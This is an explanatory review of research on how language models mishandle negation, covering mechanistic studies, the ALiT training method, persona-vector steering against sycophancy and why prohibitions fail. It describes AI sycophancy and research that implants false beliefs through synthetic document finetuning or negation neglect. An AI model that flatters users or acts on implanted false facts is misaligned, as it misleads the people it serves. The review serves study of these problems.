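# Negation neglect in language models and how it affects persona steering

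## What negation and persona steering are

Negation turns a statement into its denial, as when "Anna won" becomes "Anna did not win". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce text as if the "not" were missing. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* describes tests in which the linguist Allyson Ettinger gave BERT, a model Google released in 2018, the sentence "A robin is not a" with the last word left blank. BERT filled the gap with "robin" and "bird". By 2023, chatbots could handle negations this simple but made mistakes with more complicated ones.

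Persona steering changes the character that a model displays. Strictly, the term means adding a list of numbers to the model's internal state, or subtracting one, while the model runs. Developers can also try to shape character with written instructions or further training. Much of this work aims to remove a trait, which is a kind of negation, so models' trouble with "not" may affect it too.

A chatbot might flatter a user by calling their poem a masterpiece. There are at least four ways to apply negation to this behaviour. One can show the model the flattering reply alongside one that points out a flaw in the second stanza, and ask which is not flattering. One can write "Do not flatter the user" in its instructions. One can train the model further on many flattering replies, each with a notice that such replies are forbidden. Or one can look for the list of numbers associated with flattery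 inside the model, and subtract it while the model writes.

These four requests look alike in English but work very differently on a model. The question about the two replies tests whether a "not" affects the model's choice of answer, and a model could sort flattering replies from plain ones perfectly and still flatter the next user. The instruction (a *prohibition*, from here on) also reaches the model as text, but its "not" has to apply to every sentence the model writes afterwards. Training changes the model itself for all later conversations, and the notice is just more text in the training set. The subtraction uses a minus sign instead of the word "not", so the model has no wording to understand or misunderstand.

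### From text to the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) defines a prompt as a sequence of tokens. From this sequence, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. This is called next-token prediction, and a chatbot produces its whole reply this way.

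Logits can be used to measure a model's tendency before it writes anything. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's stated opinion on a philosophical question and two possible answers, one of which agreed with the user. They scored each model by subtracting the log probability of the other answer from that of the agreeing answer. A model that puts 80% on agreeing and 20% on disagreeing scores about 1.4, and an even split scores 0. The measure is precise but narrow. In one of their examples, an intervention made the model's written reply openly disagree with the user but did not change its choice between the two set answers.

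Between the tokens and the logits lie the layers, 46 of them in Gemma 2 27B and 64 in Qwen 3 32B, the two models in that experiment. Each token enters the first layer as a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to the list. The list as it stands at a given layer is the token's *activation*. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, write the step from one layer to the next as

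r_ℓ = r_{ℓ−1} + Attn(r_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(r_{ℓ−1} + Attn(r_{ℓ−1})),

where r_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The MLP term is a computation on each token separately. The attention term, Attn, is the only place where information passes from one token to another: for each token, units called attention heads assign weights to the tokens before it and bring in a weighted mixture of what they find there. After the last layer, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes, the model decodes the final list into its prediction of the next token.

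A "not" changes the answer only if attention carries its effect to the position where the model makes its prediction. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces part of this process. Attention heads that support the original answer in the prompt without negation pay less attention to the answer tokens when the prompt contains a negation.

Even when a model represents a negation internally, its logits may not reflect it, so a wrong answer to a negated question doesn't prove that the model missed the negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements about which country a city is in. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, distinguished true statements from false ones almost without error. Yet the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had not been trained as assistants, answered "False" to nearly everything.

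### Reading a text and training on it

What each layer does to an activation depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that stay constant while people use it. A prompt produces activations that affect the reply, but it doesn't change the weights, so nothing of it remains in the model when the conversation ends.

Training changes a model's weights. At each position in a training text, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable there. *Finetuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. The texts aren't present in later conversations, but their effect on the weights persists in all of them.

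When the notice "The following reply is forbidden" and a flattering reply appear in a prompt, the model has both in its context while it generates its answer. When they appear in training data, the model is trained to predict the tokens of both, which makes the flattering reply more probable *after the notice*. Whether the model also becomes more likely to flatter without the notice depends on how the change in the weights generalises.

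Putting a claim in a model's prompt and training it into the weights can have very different effects, even when no negation is involved. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave false facts to the small model Qwen3-8B either in the prompt or through *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on many generated documents that all imply the same claim. They used 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts. They counted a reply as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as the source. With the fact in the prompt, the original model met this standard on simple questions in 9% of cases. When it did go along with the fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from. The finetuned models stated their facts as plain knowledge and held on to them best when a user pushed back. When a false fact was present,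 a tool that translates activations into words produced terms like "false" and "wrong" for the original model, but few such terms for a finetuned model on the fact it had been trained on.

However, training can change whether a model treats text in its prompt as a quotation or as knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger also finetuned a single model on documents about ten thousand facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. When the tag held new facts that were not in the training data, the rate rose to 86%, although this model gave in more often when challenged than the models trained on one fact each.

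A language model finetuned on text labelled false or forbidden can learn the content and not the label. Researchers call this *negation neglect*, and this report uses the term only for this failure in training. According to the 2026 Czech press article *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež* (CDR.cz), models accepted invented claims in 88.6% of cases after finetuning on documents that expressly called the claims untrue. This report uses the broader term *negation failure* for any case in which a model acts as if a negation were absent, whether it is answering a question, following a prohibition or learning from a text.

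### How far a negation reaches

In linguistics, the *scope* of a negation is the part of the meaning it applies to. A reader learns that Anna did not win from both "Anna did not win" and "The next sentence is false. Anna won." But the first has the negation inside the clause, next to the verb, and never contains the claim that Anna won, whereas the second contains the full claim and negates it in a separate sentence.

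This difference is large for a system that learns by predicting tokens. Training on the first text makes "did not win" more probable after "Anna", while training on the second makes "won" more probable, at least when the warning comes before the claim. A model that then repeats the claim without the warning will state the falsehood. Order also matters. In models that process text strictly from left to right, as current chatbots do, a warning after the claim cannot change the activations of the claim's tokens, and only later positions can combine the two. In the study that CDR.cz describes, denials inside the sentence worked far better than general warnings.

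The scope of a prohibition is also often ambiguous in English. "Do not praise the poem because the user wants praise" may forbid all praise of the poem, or only praise given because the user wants it.

The form of a negation also matters. "Unflattering" means something different from "not flattering", since a neutral remark about line lengths is neither flattering nor unflattering. Even when two forms mean the same thing, models may treat them differently. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on identical content depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" carried the negation. The difference between lacking a quality and having its opposite is even more important when the negation is a minus sign.

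### Personas, traits and the steering formula

A model's *persona* is the character it displays, and a *trait* is one feature in the description of that character. Neither term implies that the model has an inner self. Flattery is a trait, though researchers more often study the related trait of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The two may be less alike than they seem. Chen and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues that found separate directions in the activations for sycophantic agreement and praise, so researchers can steer one without the other.

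A *persona vector* is such a direction, a list of numbers associated with a trait, which researchers obtain by comparing activations when the model shows the trait and when it does not. Steering then applies the formula

h' = h + αv.

Here h is a token's activation at one chosen layer and v is the vector. The experimenter sets the coefficient α, and the next layer receives h' in place of h. The model's weights don't change. A positive α pushes the activation towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away.

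Suppose h is (2, 1) and v is (1, 0), where the first number represents flattery. The *projection* of h on v, which is how far h lies along v, is 2. With α = −2, h + αv is (0, 1), which has no flattery component. With α = −3, it is (−1, 1), and the flattery component is negative. An activation that started with no flattery component, such as (0, 1), becomes (−3, 1) with the same α. The formula subtracts the same amount however much of the trait is present, so a negative α can produce the opposite of a trait when someone only wanted to remove it.

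The effect of a given α depends on the size of the model's activations. To reduce sycophancy, Kelkar and colleagues scaled v to length 1 and used α = −2000 on Gemma but −200 on Qwen, because Qwen's activations at the chosen layer are smaller. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, another 2026 paper, avoids this problem by expressing the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length.

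*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) shows the effects of adding and subtracting a sycophancy vector. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when the vector is added, but when it is subtracted, the model replies that desserts are high in sugar and fat and recommends a balanced diet.

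For sycophancy, the effect does not reliably grow with the size of α, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as growing steadily in either direction. When Chen and colleagues tested this kind of vector on nine combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between strength and effect was −0.12, too weak to show a dependable relation. On Gemma 2, honesty rose at moderate strength, collapsed at higher strength and partly recovered at the maximum. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their choice of metric is unlikely to explain such a collapse.

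Nor is there only one direction that leads away from flattery. Kelkar and colleagues also *added* vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and on average these achieved 68% of the reduction from subtracting the sycophancy vector on Gemma and 98% on Qwen, although they pointed in almost unrelated directions. (On Qwen, random vectors of the same length lowered sycophancy as well, so part of both effects there may be mere disturbance.)

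Panickssery and colleagues also compared prompting, steering and finetuning on the same trait. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the sycophantic answer over 50 multiple-choice questions was 0.63 with no intervention. Using a system prompt to request the opposite behaviour lowered it to 0.60, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. Adding the vector, which should have raised it, also lowered it to 0.60. In written answers from the smaller 7B model, which GPT-4 rated for sycophancy, steering worked as intended. The score was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted, all low on a scale that nominally ran from 1 to 10. After the 7B model was finetuned to pick sycophantic multiple-choice answers, its written answers scored 0.00, less sycophantic than before. These are small effects in models from 2023, but a developer who had tested only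 one method in one format would have mispredicted the results of the others.

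## How models process "not" in a question, and why they still answer wrongly

### The record since BERT

The usual test of negation is simple. Researchers take a question that a model answers correctly, insert a "not", and see whether the answer changes. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, did this with about 43,000 fill-in-the-blank facts. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". Depending on the kind of fact, its top answer was the same with and without the negation in anything from 0.3% to 54% of cases. (The low figure comes from dates of birth, where the predictions were often nonsense.)

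Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus in which half the sentences contained a "not". It reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen, both plain and negated, but got only about 20% right when it had to infer new ones. When they finetuned the same model to label sentences true or false, it made no errors on new sentences. So BERT could learn negation when the task required it, but predicting missing words apparently didn't. In another test, they put a stray word in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT filled the blank with "talk". Merely mentioning a word can make a model produce it, which matters for prompts that name a forbidden word.

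For a while, larger models seemed to handle negation worse than smaller ones. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) asked two families of models, with up to 6.7 billion weights, to complete openings such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". They measured how much of the probability on each model's top predictions went to words that made the sentence false, such as "medicine". In the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model did best. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that never learned what an expectorant is would be unlikely to answer "medicine". Truong and colleagues connect the trend to larger models memorising more. On tasks that required reasoning with negation, only models finetuned to follow instructions beat chance. In the same year, García-Ferrero and colleagues built a much larger test, with about 400,000 sentences. They found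 that finetuning helped but did not fully solve the problem, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why larger models can do worse on negated questions. On their two-choice questions, accuracy fell with size for some combinations of model family and prompt, rose for others, and fell and then rose for still others. They split the task into answering the plain question and telling the negated question apart from the plain one. As size increased, models got steadily better at answering the plain question, while their ability to tell the two apart stayed low and then rose abruptly.

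A small formula shows how these combine. Suppose that a model picks the right answer to the plain question with probability *a*, and that the "not" makes it switch to the other option with probability *s*. If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated question is

as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

When a model rarely switches its answer in response to "not" (*s* = 0.1), raising its accuracy on the plain question, *a*, from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers its accuracy on the negated question from 0.42 to 0.18. When it usually switches (*s* = 0.9), the same improvement raises accuracy on the negated question from 0.58 to 0.82. So a model that usually ignores the "not" gets more negated questions wrong as its knowledge improves. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with model size in all four model families when the prompt included worked examples that first answered the plain question and then switched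 the answer.

Later results on model size were more encouraging. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) gave nine instruction-tuned models a premise and asked whether a statement and its negation each followed from it. Exactly one of the two follows, so a model should give opposite answers. On one set of Wikipedia-based facts, the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model did so for 73.5% of pairs and the 70-billion-weight model for 94.8%. On short image captions, the link with size was weak, and the 22-billion-weight Mistral model often did worse than the 12-billion-weight one. Vrabcová and colleagues present their results as a counter to Truong and colleagues, but the studies differ too much to contradict each other cleanly. The 2025 models were larger and instruction-tuned, and they judged a complete sentence using supplied facts, which is probably easier than completing a negated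 sentence from memory.

The problem persists in the most recent large test, which Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported in October 2026 in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They built 105,048 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", from six existing benchmarks of facts, reasoning and questions about images. The negated prompts used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Size helped here as well, with the rate among the Gemma 3 models falling from 61% at 4 billion weights to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion.

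These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", but the screening instructions explicitly allowed unusual questions. A model that treats the "not" as a typing error and answers "Madrid" counts as a failure. The scoring by GPT-5.6 Luna looks sound, since its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 96% of decisions.

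The answers also show that the "not" has some effect. When a model changed its answer, it nearly always gave another answer of the right type, such as a different city. Models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had initially given it a high probability. They also tended to give certain replies to negated questions, which Yoon and colleagues call *negation bias*. For example, a model that usually replies "Paris" will do well when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but badly when asked the same question about France.

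### Sensitive to the "not" but still wrong

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish a "not" that has no effect on a model from one whose effect is too small. They put 162 questions into four templates each, which gave 648 items. Each item pairs a positive prompt, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", with a negative one, "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has one correct answer, in this case "frog" and "dog". They ran the items on six base models with roughly 7 billion weights each.

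Write P₊ and P₋ for the two prompts and y₊ and y₋ for their correct answers. Let ℓ_P(t) be the logit of token t after prompt P. The gap between two possible answers a and b is

Δ(P; a, b) = ℓ_P(a) − ℓ_P(b).

*Negative accuracy* is the share of items for which Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > 0. In the example, "dog" must have a higher logit than "frog" after the negative prompt. *Sensitivity* is the share of items for which

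Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > Δ(P₊; y₋, y₊).

This only requires that "dog" gains ground on "frog" when "not" replaces "indeed".

Suppose that after the positive prompt "frog" has a logit of 12 and "dog" a logit of 6. The gap Δ(P₊; dog, frog) is −6, which makes "frog" about 400 times as probable as "dog". After the negative prompt, "frog" drops to 9 and "dog" rises to 8, so the gap is −1. The gap has moved five points in the right direction, so the item counts as sensitive. But "frog" is still nearly three times as probable as "dog", so the item also counts as an error. If the gap had moved seven points, the answer would have been correct. A model can therefore respond to the "not" on almost every item and still get half of them wrong.

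Zhou and colleagues found this, as the first three columns of numbers show. The last column gives negative accuracy after an intervention on the models' later layers, discussed below.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy, late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
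| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts a tiny shift in the right direction as much as a large one, but shifts in random directions would score only about 50%. Zhou and colleagues also compared the average size of the shift with that for randomly chosen pairs of answer words, and in 500 tries per model, chance did not explain it. The results also don't depend on the specific words "frog" and "dog". Averaging several acceptable answers on each side raised negative accuracy to between 53% and 64%, still far below positive accuracy.

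The training history of OLMo-2 suggests that an accuracy near 50% on a choice between two words is not the result of guessing. In copies of the model released from different stages of training, accuracy on negative questions first drops sharply, then recovers and levels off. A model that was guessing would stay near 50% throughout. The pattern suggests that early training teaches the model to answer as if the question were positive, and that later training only partly corrects this.

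### How the "not" reaches the answer

"Not" can combine with any phrase and does not itself suggest a particular answer, so a model cannot complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is" with "dog" by adding up the words that go with "not" and the words that go with "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might process prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". In *suppression*, the model raises the logits of all kinds of X (animals) and then lowers those that are Y (frogs and newts), which leaves "dog" with a higher logit than the amphibians. In *construction*, the model forms a new representation of "not Y" in its activations, which directly raises the logits of suitable answers, such as mammals.

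They traced the process mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and in Mistral-7B. It starts with attention heads in the early layers, which carry information about the "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a probe on the activation at "amphibian" could tell almost perfectly whether a "not" had come before it. That shows the information is present, though not that the model uses it. (Some directions that researchers use to read truth from activations ignore negation all the same.)

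Next, attention in the middle layers moves the combined information to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this causally by blocking attention at the final position, a few layers at a time, so that it could receive information only from itself and from the first token of the prompt, which carries no content. Blocking attention around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. The block probably doesn't completely disrupt the model, because the last token already gives these two positions between 64% and 80% of its attention. Replacing the attention output with the output from the positive prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

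To find out what this attention carries, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer's output to show which tokens that output makes more or less likely. When Y was "gas", the middle layers promoted "solid". For "in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". Another language model checked the ten most promoted tokens at each of nine layers and found at least one related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts. It found words related to Y among the most suppressed tokens for just over 30% of the prompts.

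Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction plays the larger part. The ratio of 80 to 30 is less reliable than it looks, because one match among ninety tokens is an easy standard to meet. The logit lens may also detect suppression poorly, since the tokens that any component demotes most strongly are often hard to interpret. But the examples seem hard to explain by suppression alone. Lowering "Europe" and "Asia" would not by itself single out "inland" as an answer for places away from the sea.

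In the last step, the MLP units between about layer 17 and layer 25 of Llama turn the constructed representation into a specific answer. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one component at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". This is the least certain part of the account, because only about twenty prompts were inspected by hand, and readable components of this kind were found for eight.

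### Late heads that bring the wrong answer back

If the middle layers compute "not an amphibian" correctly, the errors must arise in later layers. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to *shortcut heads*, which are attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. These heads raise the logit of "frog" when the question contains "amphibian", with or without a "not" before it, because the two words tend to occur together. In Llama, they cluster around layer 17, just after the layers that process the negation.

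Zhou and colleagues blocked attention at the final position from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy on negative prompts rose in all six models, whereas it should have fallen if the later heads were helping. Llama-3.1 went from 50.5% to 67.8% with the block starting at layer 17, and Mistral from 45.2% to 65.9% with the block starting at layer 18. Accuracy on positive prompts was nearly at its usual level with the same layers blocked, so the late heads add little on those prompts to what the earlier layers supply. The gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts, because the starting layer reported for each model is the one that worked best on these.

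The block also leaves about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Some shortcut heads may sit too early in the network to remove without damaging the computation of "not Y", or the correction may sometimes be too weak even without a competing shortcut.

It is also unclear whether particular heads play the same role on other prompts. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), an earlier study of a much smaller model, identified a few heads that seemed responsible for the effect of "not". Disabling them made the model less sensitive to negation on the main dataset but more sensitive on a second one.

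### When the correction is too weak

Yoon and colleagues argue instead that the mechanism for negation has a built-in limit and can fail even when no other mechanism competes with it. They studied four instruction-tuned models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B, using questions with one specific answer, such as what the capital of Spain is.

In Gemma, the effect of the "not" reaches the final position in the middle layers. Most of it comes through the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of"), and hardly any comes directly from the "not". The effect shifts the activation in much the same direction whatever the question. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the individual shifts and their average was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical direction.

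Yoon and colleagues then subtracted this average shift from the activation, using the steering formula with a vector for "not" instead of a trait vector. Gemma returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. The subtraction had much less effect on Qwen3.5 9B, and its effect on Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on the layer.

After the shift, heads that look up the original answer attend less to the word "Spain", as the previous section described. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps cities among the candidate answers. Certain units in the MLP layers favour particular cities, and these tend to be the same few regardless of which city the question rules out. This explains why models have favourite answers and why they do badly when the question rules out the favourite.

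When Gemma wrongly repeats its answer, all this still happens, only less strongly. In one lookup head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the same answer.

To test whether a stronger correction would help, Yoon and colleagues amplified the changes in 606 of Gemma's failures. Removing what five lookup heads contributed from words like "Spain" left 94.9% of the wrong answers. Doubling the change in 256 of the MLP units left 58.6%, and doing both left 57.6%. In the other three models, the combined intervention left between 54% and 67%. A stronger correction can thus fix many of the failures, but in most cases the model still repeats its wrong answer.

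Describing the MLP units as promoters of alternatives is only partly accurate. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the units' effect on questions the model had handled correctly, the log probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1. At least under this intervention, the units helped mostly by making "Madrid" less likely.

Models repeat high-probability answers more often, but the lookup heads do not yet explain why. If failures come from strong support for the original answer, these heads should supply more of it in the cases that fail. Yoon and colleagues found no such difference in three of the four models, and in the fourth the heads supplied less support in the cases that failed.

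### Whether the two accounts conflict

The final logits are a sum of contributions from all the layers, so "the correction was too weak" and "the opposition was too strong" can describe the same result. In the frog example, the gap moved from −6 to −1. Perhaps the middle layers moved it to +2 and late heads pulled it back by 3. Blocking those heads would fix the answer, and so would doubling the original correction. Zhou and colleagues tried something like the first fix and Yoon and colleagues something like the second, and each corrected some of the errors but not all. The heads may even be of the same kind, since a lookup head that a "not" fails to switch off completely would behave just like a shortcut head.

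The accounts are mostly compatible on this point, and the remaining differences may come from the prompts and the models. Zhou and colleagues gave base models short templates and compared two chosen words as continuations. Yoon and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write full answers to factual questions. Removing five lookup heads did little for Gemma, while blocking all late attention added 17 points for Llama, but the second intervention is much larger. Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B, but Zhou's team used the base version and Yoon's used the chat version. Neither team tested its remedy on the other's prompts.

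The two accounts disagree more seriously about how a model finds the alternative. Zhou and colleagues argue that the content of the negated phrase guides the choice, so "not a gas" leads to "solid". Yoon and colleagues argue that the model mostly falls back on a default answer and does not reliably check it against the answer it has to avoid. The prompts may again explain the difference. "Gas" has natural counterparts in "solid" and "liquid", but "the capital of Spain" has no particular counterpart, so the model may have only a default to use.

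Either way of filling the gap could cause trouble when the instruction negates a trait. If a model interprets "not flattering" as the obvious opposite, it might act harsh, which the instruction didn't ask for. If it falls back on a default, it might still flatter, since that may well be the default for an assistant trained to please users. Neither team tested traits, so this is a guess about where to look.

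### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that a "not" already causes in a model's logits and enlarges it, more so for answers that the model favoured strongly. For a plain question x and its negated version x_neg, the target logits are

logit(x) + β [logit(x_neg) − logit(x)], with β ≥ 1.

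With β = 1, these are the model's ordinary logits for the negated question. The method picks the smallest β for which some other token's logit exceeds the original answer's by a required margin. In the experiments, this margin was the gap between the model's logits for the original answer and the runner-up on the plain question.

Suppose the plain question gives "Madrid" a logit of 14 and "Paris" 8, a lead of 6, while the negated question gives them 11 and 10. The "not" has moved the gap by 5 points in favour of "Paris", but "Madrid" still leads by 1. To put "Paris" ahead by 6, the gap has to move by 12, so β is 12/5, or 2.4, and the target logits are 6.8 for "Madrid" and 12.8 for "Paris". If the plain question had given "Madrid" only 10, the same shift would have put "Paris" 3 points ahead, more than the required 2, and β would have stayed at 1. Training then adjusts the weights to bring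 the model's predictions for negated questions closer to the targets. A second term in the objective penalises any change in its answers to plain questions.

Yoon and colleagues applied this to Gemma 3 12B with about 15,000 question pairs from one of their six benchmarks. On new questions from that benchmark, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97%. On the other five it rose from 47% to 85%, so the effect was not tied to the wording or the facts in the training set. At least 97% of the changed answers were still of the right type, and the average score on four general tests of ability fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

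Standard training methods also made the model change its answer, but with worse side effects. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the original answer, changed nearly 100% of answers on the training benchmark, but only 54% of the replacements were of the right type. With direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer an alternative over the original answer, only 43% were. Ordinary finetuning on example alternatives kept the type right, but the model gave the same few answers to almost everything. It scored 8 on a measure of diversity, compared with 91 for the unmodified model and 87 for ALiT.

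ALiT's benefit is less clear when the answer to avoid is also the model's default answer. In a separate breakdown, the original model changed its answer in 34% of these cases, the model with ordinary finetuning in 19%, and the ALiT model in 40%. The breakdown gives ALiT 67% for the remaining cases, which is hard to reconcile with overall rates of 85% and 97%, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Even on the favourable reading, the ALiT model repeats its default answer more often than not.

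## Why instructions not to do something can fail

A prohibition has to hold for the whole reply and usually forbids something the model would otherwise do, unlike the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" How often a model complies, and how people can check, depends on what the instruction forbids.

### Words, actions and traits

The easiest prohibition to study is a ban on a single word, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'", because a program can check whether the word appears in the reply. Researchers have studied such bans closely in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and less directly in nine others.

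It is harder to check whether a model has avoided a forbidden action. A model told not to delete any files could overwrite them instead, and its reply might not mention deleting or overwriting anything. The best-known figures come from 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those models only judged whether other people should do something.

A forbidden trait, as in "Do not be sycophantic", has the least clear boundary. "This is a strong opening" is flattery if the poem is bad and an accurate remark if it is good, so someone has to judge each reply in context. None of the studies in this section gave a model such an instruction. The closest evidence comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who found that a system prompt requesting the opposite of sycophancy had only a small effect on Llama 2.

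Longer replies also give a model more chances to break a prohibition. Suppose a model breaks one in 2% of its sentences, independently. A one-sentence reply then breaks it 2% of the time, but a thirty-sentence reply breaks it at least once about 45% of the time. Failure rates for one-word answers are therefore a poor guide to long replies.

### The pull of a forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each have an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The prompts covered facts, idioms, common sense and odd invented scenes. The model answered each prompt with and without an added line forbidding the obvious word.

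Rana describes the outcome as a contest between two pressures. *Semantic pressure* pulls the model towards the forbidden word. It is the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it, summed over the ways of writing it:

P₀ = Σ_s P(s | prompt without the prohibition).

Here s stands for each variant of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". A variant counts only if the word ends there, which excludes "Parisian". *Constraint pressure* is the push away from the word caused by the prohibition. It has no formula of its own, but Rana measures its effect as the *suppression* P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the same probability with the prohibition in the prompt. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the suppression is 0.3, and the model still says "Paris" more often than not.

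Rana sampled 16 replies to each prompt with the prohibition in place, 40,000 in all. The model used the forbidden word in 5.4% of replies where P₀ was below 0.2, in 14% to 22% where it was between 0.2 and 0.8, and in 43.9% where it was above 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around this trend. So the prohibition had a large effect even in the hardest cases, but it failed most often where the model was most inclined to use the word.

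These conditions are harsh because the instruction forbids the only correct answer and the model has to reply with one word. It must either break the rule or answer badly.

To look for causes, Rana compared the 624 prompts on which the model's most probable answer broke the rule with the 1,876 on which it did not. At equal semantic pressure, the prohibition suppressed the word far less in the failures, with a gap of 67 percentage points on the 1,071 prompts where the forbidden word is a single token. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 before the prohibition is added, the prompt can only count as a failure if "Paris" is still highly probable afterwards. But a gap this large suggests that the prohibition tends to work either almost completely or hardly at all.

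In 27% of the failures, the prohibition made the forbidden word more probable, compared with 13% of the successes. Rana calls this *priming*, because naming the word seems to act as a cue for it. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third, the probability stayed the same or fell only slightly. Priming is the typical failure when semantic pressure is low. This is partly true by definition, since a word that starts with a probability below 0.2 can hardly become the top answer unless that probability rises.

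The first version of Rana's paper attributed far more violations to priming, 87.5%, on the grounds that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the "do not". Rana later found errors in the code, reran every experiment, and checked how often the same attention pattern occurs when the model complies. It occurs in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so it can't explain why the model fails.

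The feed-forward layers (the MLPs in the first section) differ more clearly between responses where the model complied and those where it failed. Rana split the forbidden word's final logit into each layer's contributions. On prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the last layer's feed-forward units added 9.7 when the model complied and 12.4 when it failed. Attention in the same layer subtracted 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, so it worked against the forbidden word, unlike the shortcut heads that Zhou and colleagues found. Together, the feed-forward units and attention added about 3.2 more in failures, which would multiply the word's odds by about 24 if all other words' logits stayed the same. Without the prohibition, these contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. The difference therefore arises when the model processes the prohibition, not from a stronger prior habit of giving those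 answers.

Rana also tested this causally by replacing the activation after one layer, at the position where the model chooses its answer, with the activation from the run without the prohibition. Where the model had complied, the swap raised the forbidden word's probability, by 0.38 when made at the last layer. Where the model had failed, the swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition had strengthened the word in those activations. This is weak evidence that priming causes most failures, because the 250 prompts in this test came in equal numbers from five levels of semantic pressure, so low-pressure failures count for much more here than in the full set.

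### Text between the prohibition and the reply

Developers usually put prohibitions at the start of a conversation, which may run to thousands of words. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when other text follows the prohibition. The title refers to psychological experiments in which trying not to think of a white bear made people think of it more, an effect known as *ironic rebound*.

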